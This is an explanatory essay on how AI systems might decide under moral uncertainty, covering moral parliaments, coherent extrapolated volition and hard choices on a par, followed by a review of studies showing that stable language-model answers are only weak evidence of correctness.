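The simplest rule, "my favourite theory", allows whatever the most credible theory allows, which here means treating either Ada or Ben. "My favourite option" picks the choice most likely to be permissible. If each theory permits only its top-scoring choices, treating Ada is certain to be permissible, while treating Ben has a 45 percent chance of being permissible. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means multiplying each score by the credence in its theory and choosing the option with the highest total, which is Ada with 15.2, against 9.7 for Ben and 6.05 for Cho.

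The fourth rule is the moral parliament. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it from an idea of Nick Bostrom's. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. In the version Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates believe while bargaining that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a small group has something to trade. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. In the clinic, 55 of the 100 delegates want Ada and the other 45 have no objection to her.

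Ada therefore wins under every rule, while Ben wins only under the first, and there he shares the win. Now suppose Ada gets her dose from another hospital. My favourite theory picks Ben, and so does expected choiceworthiness. My favourite option picks Cho, because theories with a combined credence of 55 percent rank her above Ben, and the parliament elects her by 55 votes to 45 if the delegates have nothing to trade. (My favourite option is the acceptability share again, with theories in place of weights, and it ignores the size of the stakes in the same way.)

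Ben's lead in expected choiceworthiness also depends on the exchange rate between theories. If a point in the first row were worth only 0.4 of a point in the others, Cho would beat him by 4.7 to 4.3. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, doubts that such rates can be set non-arbitrarily. He compares a theory that maximises total well-being with one that maximises average well-being. If one unit of the average counts as much as one unit of the total, the average theory has almost no influence on most choices, but any other rate looks arbitrary.

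Ada remains a winner at any exchange rate and with any credences, because no theory in the table ranks anybody above her. When the theories agree, the doctor doesn't have to settle which one is right or how to combine them.

### Acting where no theory objects

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend choosing an option that is better on one moral view and worse on none. In their example, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she takes seriously the view that it does. They conclude that ordering the foie gras would be inappropriate in some sense even if animals turn out not to matter. Critics such as Brian Weatherson reply that what she ought to do depends only on which view is true. But the argument still succeeds, because someone who cares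 about acting rightly has a reason to avoid a risk of wrongdoing when she gives up nothing by avoiding it.

It matters what the theories agree about. In another of the book's cases, a doctor called Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the vial is slightly worse than giving it all to the woman if the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing (49 against 50), and slightly worse than giving it all to the chimpanzee if it counts fully (98 against 100).

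Splitting the vial is therefore wrong under both theories. But its expected choiceworthiness is 73.5, compared with 50 for each of the other options, and most people would think Susan reckless to choose anything else. An AI that discarded every option that was wrong under all the theories would discard the one with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Agreement that an option falls short of the best is therefore not a reason to reject it. Agreement is a good guide when every theory ranks one option at least as high as each alternative, as with Ada.

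Theories can also agree about a policy while disagreeing about every decision under it. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that following one's favourite theory gives consistent choices over time. Gustafsson later found a problem with this approach. Suppose a person gives two theories equal credence and knows that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 60 percent, though she can't tell which. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. If she follows her favourite theory, she will take the first option. But before the argument arrives, that policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, on each theory, while always compromising has a value of 4.

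An AI delegated a long series of decisions would find no agreement here if it looked at them one at a time, because at each decision one theory prefers 5 to 4 and the other prefers 4 to 1. It would have to compare whole policies to find that both theories favour compromise.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

An early proposal made agreement a condition for an AI to act at all. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI's goal should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense he wants box B. Fred's extrapolated volition is what he would want after many more such corrections, to his moral beliefs as well as his factual ones.

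The extrapolation could go badly in several ways, for which Yudkowsky coined terms:

- **Spread** is unpredictability in what a person would want. If all anybody can say is that Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana once he had one but would complain if he didn't get one.
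- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now.

Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions have little spread or muddle and there is no strong disagreement. It differs from a majority vote because a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent.

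The AI was to act only on the coherent parts because elsewhere it would be guessing, with humanity's future at stake. When spread and muddle grew too large, it was to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely" if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. Where the spread came from decisions people had not yet made, the AI was to keep the options open until they made them.

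The standard was also stricter for bringing something about than for preventing it. Suppose our distant descendants have an 80 percent chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could follow. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying it. Most rules about stable decisions treat approving and rejecting an action alike, but they could include this asymmetry, so that an AI might need much less agreement to halt a transplant than to order one.

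Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demoted these rules because he had come to worry that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design with something better. A unanimity requirement protects whatever is already in place, including mistakes. He moved the rules to a list of optional features for a pleasant future world, which might appear in the AI's starting design only if they didn't get in the way of replacing that design.

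The proposal looks for agreement among the views people would hold with more knowledge and longer reflection, whereas a poll of moral theories looks for it among existing views. Yudkowsky wanted to guard against errors like slavery, which many people once considered normal and harmless. He wanted the AI to find out which present practices people would later regard with the horror they now feel at slavery, and he suggested keeping chimpanzees in cages as a candidate. A consensus among the views of the day can be stable and still wrong, and the extrapolation was meant to expose such errors by perturbing those views. Nobody has built such an extrapolation. An AI that judges a case by utilitarianism and then by Kant's ethics (supposing that it really applies each when asked) tests only views that somebody has already written down.

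### What agreement can miss

The list of theories may leave out the right one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a utility function that has hundreds of parts, one for each drive in human psychology. If programmers copy only the first ten, the AI may protect people from harm at the expense of their liberty, because liberty was the eleventh part. Suppose that, in the clinic example, the hospital had promised the dose to Cho a month ago. A theory that treats promises as binding would put her first, but no combination of the three theories in the table puts her above Ada.

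Theories may also share an assumption about who counts. Newberry and Ord describe a diner called Kira who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of pigs matters too but that of clams is negligible, 10 percent that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20 percent that eating pork is forbidden. "My favourite theory" recommends the pie and "my favourite option" the linguine, while expected choiceworthiness and the parliament would probably recommend the curry.

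Without the 10 percent theory, though, none of the remaining three ranks the curry above the linguine. Two prefer the linguine because Kira would enjoy it more, and the third permits both. A test across those three theories would reveal no objection to choosing the linguine over the curry, because the only theory on which clams matter was missing.

Adding theories improves the coverage of the perturbations, but a unanimity rule gives every theory on the list a veto. Newberry and Ord mention a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. If that theory were on the list, an AI could never send an ambulance down a country road in summer, because the drive would kill insects. Expected choiceworthiness has a similar weakness, called fanaticism, in which a theory with very low credence can dominate the total if its scores are extreme enough. Someone therefore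 has to decide which theories to include, just as someone has to choose the weightings behind an acceptability share.

Counting theories is also misleading. Newberry and Ord imagine a person with 90 percent credence in utilitarianism, split evenly between ten variants, and 10 percent in egoism. Each variant then has 9 percent, so under "my favourite theory", the rule of following the theory with the highest credence, she should be an egoist. A report that ten of eleven theories agree can likewise overstate the agreement if the ten are near copies. Even theories that look different may come from people with similar upbringings and interests. MacAskill and colleagues list culture, religion, peers and attachment to the status quo among the sources of moral bias, and note that people usually can't detect such biases in themselves. If a bias affects every theory on the list, the theories will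 agree on the verdicts it distorts as readily as on correct ones, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement will be close to 1.

Defenders of the unanimity argument can accept all this and still point out that agreement removes one reason for doubt. If Ada comes first on every theory in the table, learning which of the three is correct would not improve the doctor's choice. Suppose the doctor reserves 5 percent of her credence for theories she hasn't thought of and divides the other 95 percent among these three. If she has the facts right and has applied each theory properly, the chance that treating Ada is a moral mistake is at most 5 percent. If Ada isn't available and the doctor has to choose between Ben and Cho, the chance of a mistake is at least 42 percent whichever she picks.

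This is an advantage, but the 5 percent is the doctor's own estimate of how complete her list is, and people are poor at such estimates. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who called themselves 98 percent certain were wrong about 30 percent of the time. They expect overconfidence in ethics too, where nobody can check the answers. The 5 percent limit also holds only if the doctor has her facts right.

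### When the theories share a forecast

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a case in which the difficulty is factual. A small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. One contains insulin that could keep dozens of diabetics alive if a military blockade of the country continues, and the other contains an unconscious patient.

Szabo and Modgil argue that an AI shouldn't use fixed credences in moral theories, because some theories are harder to apply well in some situations. For example, a theory that requires predicting consequences deserves less weight when a robot has no time to predict them. Their method multiplies each credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the credences so that they add to 1. Unusually, the factor can differ between actions. A robot choosing between two rooms can therefore have a high credence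 in a theory when it evaluates the right-hand room and a low credence in the same theory when it evaluates the left.

In the paper's main example, the robot begins with 60 percent credence in act utilitarianism, which requires calculating the consequences of each action, and 40 percent in two-level utilitarianism, which requires following a rule where one exists and calculating otherwise. The robot is short of computing power, so every calculation gets a factor of 0.1. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, and following a rule gets a factor of 1.

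| | Score, left room | Adjusted credence | Score, right room | Adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 60% | 0 | 13% |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 40% | 3 | 87% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but the robot goes to the right one. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible whenever the context can shift the credences freely and the method of combining theories responds to those shifts, as the standard rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness does. They compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which, for example, a college admits women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall, because more women apply to the departments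 that reject most people. They don't consider the violation a defect, and they think ignoring context would be worse.

If the theorem correctly allows such cases, an AI can't base a decision solely on agreement among all theories. But the violation requires credences that differ between actions. Applying either column of credences to both rooms puts the left room ahead by exactly 1 point. With a single set of credences, the standard rule can never overturn a unanimous ranking.

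The reversal in the example also depends on where act utilitarianism's scale starts, which makes it weak evidence that the robot should overrule both theories. Both theories reach their scores for the left room by calculation, so both get the same discount there, rescaling cancels it, and the left room scores 2.2 with or without the adjustment. The right room wins because its credence shifts towards the theory that gives it 3 points, which raises its total from 1.2 to 2.61. Adding 3 points to both of act utilitarianism's scores makes them 4 and 3. This changes nothing on what MacAskill and colleagues call an interval scale, since the theory still ranks the left room higher by the same amount. But the totals become 4 for the left room and 3 for the right, and the violation disappears.

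The story also gives a stronger reason not to rely on agreement. Both theories favour the insulin because the robot has hastily predicted that the blockade will last. In Szabo and Modgil's telling, a more thorough analysis would have found that the blockade would probably end fairly soon. Insulin would then no longer be scarce, and both theories would presumably send the robot to the patient. Both relied on the same bad forecast, so their agreement was not independent support for choosing the insulin. Similarly, a single faulty kidney measurement misplaced patients under every weighting of waiting time. The direct remedy is to change the forecast and see whether the theories still agree.

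### Choices where neither option is better

All the rules so far assume that a theory can rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues note that some theories can't be represented by scores, because they treat certain values as incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks many of the choices people care about most resist ranking for a different reason.

In an example from *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017), somebody tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judges that neither tastes better to her. She then adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would now be better than the sorbet. But she may reasonably judge that it still tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet, just very different. So the original pie was not better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good. Chang calls this fourth relation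 being "on a par". Options on a par are comparable, and typically each is better in some respects while neither is at least as good overall.

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies this to someone deciding whether to be an accountant or a musician. Raising the accountant's salary by $500 a year improves that job but doesn't necessarily make it better than being a musician.

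In such a case the judgment "neither is better" is stable under small changes, whereas any improvement to one option would overturn a judgment that the two are exactly equal. So a stability test can't separate a settled choice from a hard one. An AI may keep reporting that neither career is better as the salary in one rises by $500, then $1,000, then $1,500, and the person still won't know which to choose.

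An AI that must name a winner and gives each career a single score can't represent parity, because one score will be higher or the two will be equal. It may put accounting ahead by 3 points and keep choosing it under every change worth less than 3. That lead comes from the scoring method, so its stability doesn't show that accounting is better. Scoring pay and artistic pleasure separately isn't enough either. A program could list every job that no alternative beats on both, but the list might include a miserable job that pays one dollar more than the rest, alongside the two careers that are hard to choose between. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents built on this kind of optimisation are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. An agent that can't identify the hard cases can't refer them to a person, and Wang doubts that putting a human in the loop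 is an adequate fix.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts that machines will make many decisions for us, but wants engineers to design them to recognise hard choices and let people make those. She holds that the relation between the options in a hard choice never makes it permissible to decide by flipping a coin. Kozlovski explains that a person instead commits herself to one of the options, say by becoming someone who puts art before financial security, and that this commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before. If an AI chose for her, she would lose that power to shape her own life, however well it predicted what she would have chosen. An AI's accuracy is no argument for delegating hard choices to it, because they have no correct answer for it to find.

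Other philosophers accept the pattern in these judgments but explain it without parity. One explanation is ignorance. If one career is in fact better by the equivalent of $5,000 a year, but nobody can tell which, the person still won't be able to tell after the accountant's salary rises by $500. The other explanation is vagueness, or indeterminacy, which Chang associates with John Broome among others. The phrase "better career" may not specify exactly how to weigh money against artistic pleasure. Accounting is better on some reasonable ways of making the phrase precise, music is better on others, and an extra $500 changes the result on only a few.

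Chang answers the appeal to ignorance by arguing that people have authority over how things taste to them, so the diner already has all the information she needs. If the cream is too slight an improvement to be sure of, she can add more until the pie is definitely better than before. But two versions of the same pie are easier to compare than a pie and a sorbet, so an improvement big enough to notice in the pie might still be too small to settle whether it is better than the sorbet. Extending the argument from desserts to careers is also an extrapolation, as Chang acknowledges, since nobody has the same authority over which career would be better for them.

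Chang responds to the appeal to vagueness by arguing that a vague choice can always be settled arbitrarily, by making the concept precise in one way or another, and that this doesn't fit hard choices. Her argument is persuasive for a choice like whether to have children, but a defender of vagueness could say that a choice can be both vague and momentous, and that its importance is reason enough not to settle it arbitrarily.

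The three readings have different consequences for an AI.

| Reading | Why a small improvement doesn't settle the choice | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | The options are neither better, worse nor equal | The person whose commitment it would be |
| Ignorance | The improvement is smaller than the uncertainty | Whoever knows more, which might be the AI |
| Vagueness | "Better" has no exact boundary here | Anybody who makes it precise in a reasonable way, including an AI |

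All three predict that "neither is better" will survive a $500 raise, so an AI can't work out which row it is in by repeating such tests. New information is more useful. If the person spends a month in each job and one then seems clearly better, she was probably just ignorant before. If she learns everything she can about both and still can't rank them, ignorance is a less plausible explanation, and the argument that an AI should decide because it knows more is weaker.

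## Tests with known answers: how often stable answers are wrong

Exam questions have known answers, unlike the choice between accounting and music, so a researcher can change a question slightly, see whether a model's answer changes, and then check whether the answer was right. With enough questions, the researcher can estimate the likelihood ratio of stability.

The most useful count so far of how often stable answers are wrong comes from researchers at the investment company Vanguard. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four finance collections. Two collections come from the Level 1 and Level 2 exams for Chartered Financial Analysts, and one comes from an exam for market technicians. The fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables.

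The study perturbed the questions in up to ten ways, with three variants of each. Some variants changed only the answer options, by shuffling them, relabelling them or rewording the wrong ones. Others paraphrased the question, translated it, added true background or irrelevant text, swapped interchangeable conditions, or varied the instructions about how to reason. One kind of variant turned the question into its opposite, which changed the right answer. One language model wrote the variants and another checked them before the tested model received them.

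For each question and each kind of perturbation, the study then scored the agreement between a model's original answer and its answers to the three variants from 0 to 1. It counted the answer as stable if the score was at least 0.8. For multiple-choice questions the score is $1 - H/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of answers compared and $H$ is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Four matching answers score 1 and a single different answer lowers the score to 0.59, so a multiple-choice answer is stable only if it is the same all four times.

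| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 |
| Unstable | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 |
| Total | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 60.2 percent of the wrong answers were stable, but 92.5 percent of the right answers were stable too. Dividing 92.5 by 60.2 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which raises the odds that an answer is right from 10.5:1 for all answers to 16.1:1 for stable ones. Stability is therefore evidence of correctness here, but the error rate is only a third lower among stable answers, at 5.8 percent compared with 8.7 percent for all answers.

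### Why an unstable answer is more informative

Of the unstable answers, 33.7 percent were wrong, almost four times the overall rate. Instability was about 5.3 times as common among wrong answers (39.8 percent) as among right ones (7.5 percent). Failing the stability test is therefore fairly strong evidence that an answer is wrong, while passing it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Because 89.7 percent of answers were stable, their error rate can't be very far from the overall rate. It was 5.8 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for the unstable answers and 8.7 percent overall. The unstable answers' error rate can be much further from the overall rate because they make up only 10.3 percent of the total.

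Write $s_R$ for the share of right answers that are stable and $s_W$ for the share of wrong answers that are stable. The two ratios are

$$\text{stability: } \frac{s_R}{s_W} \qquad\qquad \text{instability: } \frac{1-s_W}{1-s_R}$$

If right answers are stable more often than wrong ones, the instability ratio, $(1-s_W)/(1-s_R)$, is larger than the stability ratio, $s_R/s_W$, exactly when $s_R + s_W$ is more than 1. In the finance study the sum is 1.53. Making the right answers even more stable would raise the stability ratio only slightly, to 1.66 if every right answer were stable. It would raise the instability ratio much more, because $1-s_R$ would shrink towards zero.

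Zhang and colleagues also report that the odds of error are 8.2 times as high for unstable answers as for stable ones. That figure is the product of the two ratios, 1.5 for stability and 5.3 for instability, so most of it comes from instability. As a measure of how reassuring stability is, 8.2 is far too high.

Instability isn't proof of error either. Two thirds of the unstable answers were right, because right answers far outnumbered wrong ones overall.

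### How firm the figure of 1.5 is

The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, an average of 29 per question. Each question can appear up to ten times, once per kind of perturbation, in each of six set-ups that combined a tested model with different models for writing and checking the variants. One question that a model consistently gets wrong can therefore add dozens of stable errors to the table, so the uncertainty around 1.5 is much larger than it would be with 23,170 independent observations.

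The share of errors that were stable also varied a lot between collections.

| Collection | Errors | Stable errors | Share stable | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst exam, Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% | 2.1 |
| Analyst exam, Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% | 1.7 |
| Market technicians | 630 | 377 | 60% | 1.7 |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% | 1.2 |

The last column is 1 divided by the share of errors that were stable, so on FinQA passing the test can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1.2. It is surprising that most FinQA errors were stable, because FinQA has no answer options and a model could give many different wrong answers. Perhaps the models misread the same row of a table each time, which would produce the same wrong number however the question was phrased. Perturbations that alter answer options also can't be used on FinQA, so the test was not the same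 for every collection.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the stable errors aren't borderline cases, because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 only reduces them from 7.2 to 5.05 percent of all observations, with little change above 0.6. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a set of four multiple-choice answers can't score between 0.59 and 1, so moving the threshold within that range can't reclassify any set.

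Better evidence comes from the answers themselves. In 77.7 percent of the stable errors, the model gave an identical wrong answer to every variant. The share was 100 percent when only the order, labels or wording of the options changed, and 69 percent for paraphrases. (For added irrelevant text it was 0 out of 67, which is hard to square with a passing score for stability, so the overall share may be too low.)

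Mistakes in the answer key would bias the ratio downwards, because the study counts a stable error when a model steadily gives the right answer and the key is wrong. Such cases may be rare, since the questions come from professional exams with validated answers. But if they made up even 1 percent of the observations, moving them to the "stable and right" cell would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 1.7, and at 2 percent it would rise to 1.9.

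A more basic limit is that all the questions have factual answers and none of the perturbations changes anybody's values. A bond has the same yield whether or not the test-taker cares about fairness between generations. In the lung case, this method could test an AI's estimates of who will survive, because doctors eventually find out, but not the 20 points for being under 18, because there is no answer key for that number. So the figure of 1.5 doesn't carry over to moral decisions, where the ratio might be higher or lower and can't be measured this way.

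### Asking the same question fifty times

Many people test a model's stability by asking the same question again, without changing it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied this with 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who put each of their assigned questions to a model 50 times. They collected 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano. These models date from April 2025, so the error rates are an outdated guide to what current models know, but the relation between agreement and error is of more lasting interest.

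Half the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. On 77 percent of its GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time. Its usual answer was wrong in 48 percent of those results (95 percent confidence interval 40 to 56), only about 4 points below its 52 percent error rate across all GPQA results.

GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but about equally accurate, so its consistency was a weaker sign that an answer was correct. Mini reached 80 percent agreement on 62 percent of the same science questions and was wrong on 36 percent of those. In a separate comparison, prompting mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate among its high-agreement answers to 28 percent.

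The other half were competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement tracked correctness better there for every model, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.59, against 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions. A model that can't solve a question can easily keep choosing the same option when there are only four, whereas bad reasoning tends to produce different answers when a thousand are possible. This isn't a general rule, though, because FinQA's answers are also numbers and its errors were the most stable of all.

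Ding then shuffled the answer options for 48 of the science questions. GPT-4.1's usual answer had the same content in every order for only 56 percent of the questions, and mini's for 35 percent. Both models avoided option D, picking it about 15 percent of the time, regardless of where the right answer was. Many answers that looked stable on repetition therefore partly reflected a preference for certain positions. Repeating the question can't reveal that preference because the options stay in the same order.

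On 28 percent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. A few of these questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

A small follow-up suggests the problem persists in models newer than GPT-4.1. On 48 science questions asked ten times each, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36 percent of its high-agreement answers. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20 percent and was slightly more accurate overall. With so few questions, the true gap could easily be smaller, but there is no sign that the more consistent model deserved more trust.

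### Agents that take the same wrong route

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, can vary in the steps it takes as well as in its answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The agents could search for a document, read it, and submit an answer. Each model tried each question ten times. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten attempts used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more.

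Accuracy was 82 to 87 percent on consistent questions and 41 to 65 percent on inconsistent ones, depending on the model. Part of the gap arises because models tend to answer easy questions both correctly and by similar routes. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta still found a link between consistency and accuracy for three of the four models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Under a more forgiving scoring rule, consistent attempts did better than inconsistent ones even on hard questions, by 9 to 16 points. Under the stricter rule, the pattern seemed to reverse. Models were consistent in 61 combinations of a model and a hard question, and in 52 of these the answer counted as wrong. But about 30 percent of those 52 errors were only differences of wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". A high failure rate was also built into the definition of a hard question, since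 a question counted as hard if the four models averaged less than 40 percent on it.

That leaves roughly 36 cases in which an agent repeatedly took much the same route to a wrong answer. A majority vote over three attempts raised accuracy by at most 2 points, because an early wrong step tended to lead each attempt to the same mistake.

The published percentages are detailed enough to work out approximate ratios for these studies and compare them with the finance exams.

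| Study and model | Right answers that were stable | Wrong answers that were stable | Stability ratio | Instability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, both models | 93% | 60% | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1, science | 83% | 71% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 mini reasoning in steps, science | 73% | 39% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Mehta, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 61% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Mehta, GPT-5 | 76% | 46% | 1.7 | 3.9 |
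| Mehta, Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 32% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Mehta, Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The rows measure different things, so small differences between them mean little. But no stability ratio is above 2.3, and instability is the stronger evidence in every row except the last, Llama's. We would expect this exception from the algebra, because Llama was consistent on only about 30 percent of the questions, and inconsistency that common is weak evidence.

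Mehta's results also suggest that stability is not just another measure of confidence, because repeated attempts contain some information about correctness that a model's own rating lacks. Three of the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each attempt. In random pairs of one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the model's behaviour varied more on the wrong one 65 to 74 percent of the time. Its stated confidence was lower on the wrong one only 48 to 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

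### How training can make errors more stable

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer, a stage called post-training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 22,000 factual questions to compare five open models before and after post-training. They counted an error as confident if the model gave its wrong answer an average probability of at least 95 percent per word or word fragment.

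Before post-training, the five models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each. Afterwards they made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. The chat format explains some of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the questions in the same plain format as the original models, those three made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as they had before post-training.

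Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers for each of these errors, with some randomness in the choice of words, and 68.4 percent came back as the same false answer. This defeated semantic entropy, a popular method for detecting errors that samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the groups are. A wrong answer showed more spread than a right one 78 percent of the time before post-training, but only 51 percent of the time afterwards, which is barely better than guessing.

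Suppose a model has no useful information about whether a minor poet was born in Lyon or Lille, and gives Lyon a probability of 55 percent and Lille 45 percent. The chance that ten samples all name the same city is about 0.3 percent, so repeated sampling would almost always reveal the guess. If training raises Lyon to 97 percent without adding any information about the poet, the chance of ten identical answers rises to about 74 percent, even though Lyon is no more likely to be right.

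Huang and colleagues trace part of the change to the mathematics of preference training. In a common version, direct preference optimisation, the training data are pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Let $\Delta$ be how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, on a logarithmic scale. Training minimises

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) < 0$$

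where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The slope on the right is negative for every finite $\Delta$. However large the gap already is, widening it lowers $L$ a little more, so training never reaches a point where the model favours the preferred response enough. If the model knows the relevant fact, this does little harm. If it doesn't, the same pressure can make one guess dominate the others. People also tend to prefer assertive answers, which pushes in the same direction.

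To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues capped the gap, setting a lower cap when the original model was unsure. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B, a small model, made 1,559 confident errors with the cap, 35 percent fewer than the 2,409 it made without it. Its accuracy was also higher with the cap, at 47.6 percent compared with 43.8 percent.

After one pass, though, the ceiling made almost no difference (1,591 errors against 1,630). The model already made about 1,600 confident errors at the start of this experiment because it had been through post-training. So the missing ceiling explains why confident errors multiply during long preference training, but not most of the errors the model started with. An earlier training stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, also narrows the range of answers it gives.

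If training makes both right and wrong answers more stable, $s_R$ and $s_W$ approach 100 percent and the stability ratio approaches 1. A developer could then report that a new model is far more stable than the last one, even though each stable answer would be weaker evidence of correctness than before.

It is uncertain how far this has gone in the strongest models. Huang and colleagues tested five small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are much more capable and have also been through post-training, yet instability was still a useful sign of error in the finance exams. Those exams changed the questions instead of repeating them, which may have exposed guesses that repetition would have missed.

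### A distraction that repetition doesn't reveal

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) shows how much the choice of perturbation matters. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in a clean version and a version with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Half the prompts also asked for an explanation. Each model answered each version five times, at the setting meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible.

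The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, from about 59 to 46 percent. Consistency across the five repetitions stayed between 0.86 and 0.88, where 1 means the same answer every time, so repeating the question would not have revealed the drop in accuracy. Comparing a model's answers with and without the passage could have exposed the problem, since the passage doesn't change the correct answer. But making that comparison in a real case requires knowing which part is irrelevant, and someone who knew that might not need the model's help.

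The average combines small shifts in opposite directions. When the passage was present, consistency fell by 0.015 in the 17 models that reason at length by default. It rose by about 0.017 in the five models with no such reasoning mode, which lost at least as much accuracy as the first group and so tended to give their wrong answers more consistently. The shifts are small and five models are few, but they suggest that an answer that varies can be a sign that the system might still give the right one.

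The passage reduced accuracy most on problems that the models had rated as easy, by 17.6 points in the quarter of cases rated easiest compared with 6.1 points in the quarter rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because the models had never solved 42 percent of the hardest-rated cases even without the passage, so it couldn't lower their accuracy on those. Still, a reviewer who checked only the problems that a model rated as difficult would have missed the ones where accuracy fell most.

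### Choosing the steadier model

Stability is weak evidence about any single answer, and the evidence for using it to choose between AI systems is also poor. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant passage affected Claude Sonnet 4 least of all 38 models, but the model's accuracy was only average. Qwen3.7 Max was also among the least affected, and it was the most accurate. A model unaffected by a distraction may give the right answer both with and without it, or the same wrong answer both times.

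Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that more consistent models did worse in one medical setting. They measured a different kind of consistency, which is whether a model that produces something to a specification later agrees that it meets the specification. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers its own question. They compared this consistency across ten models with how often each model repeated errors that physicians had confirmed.

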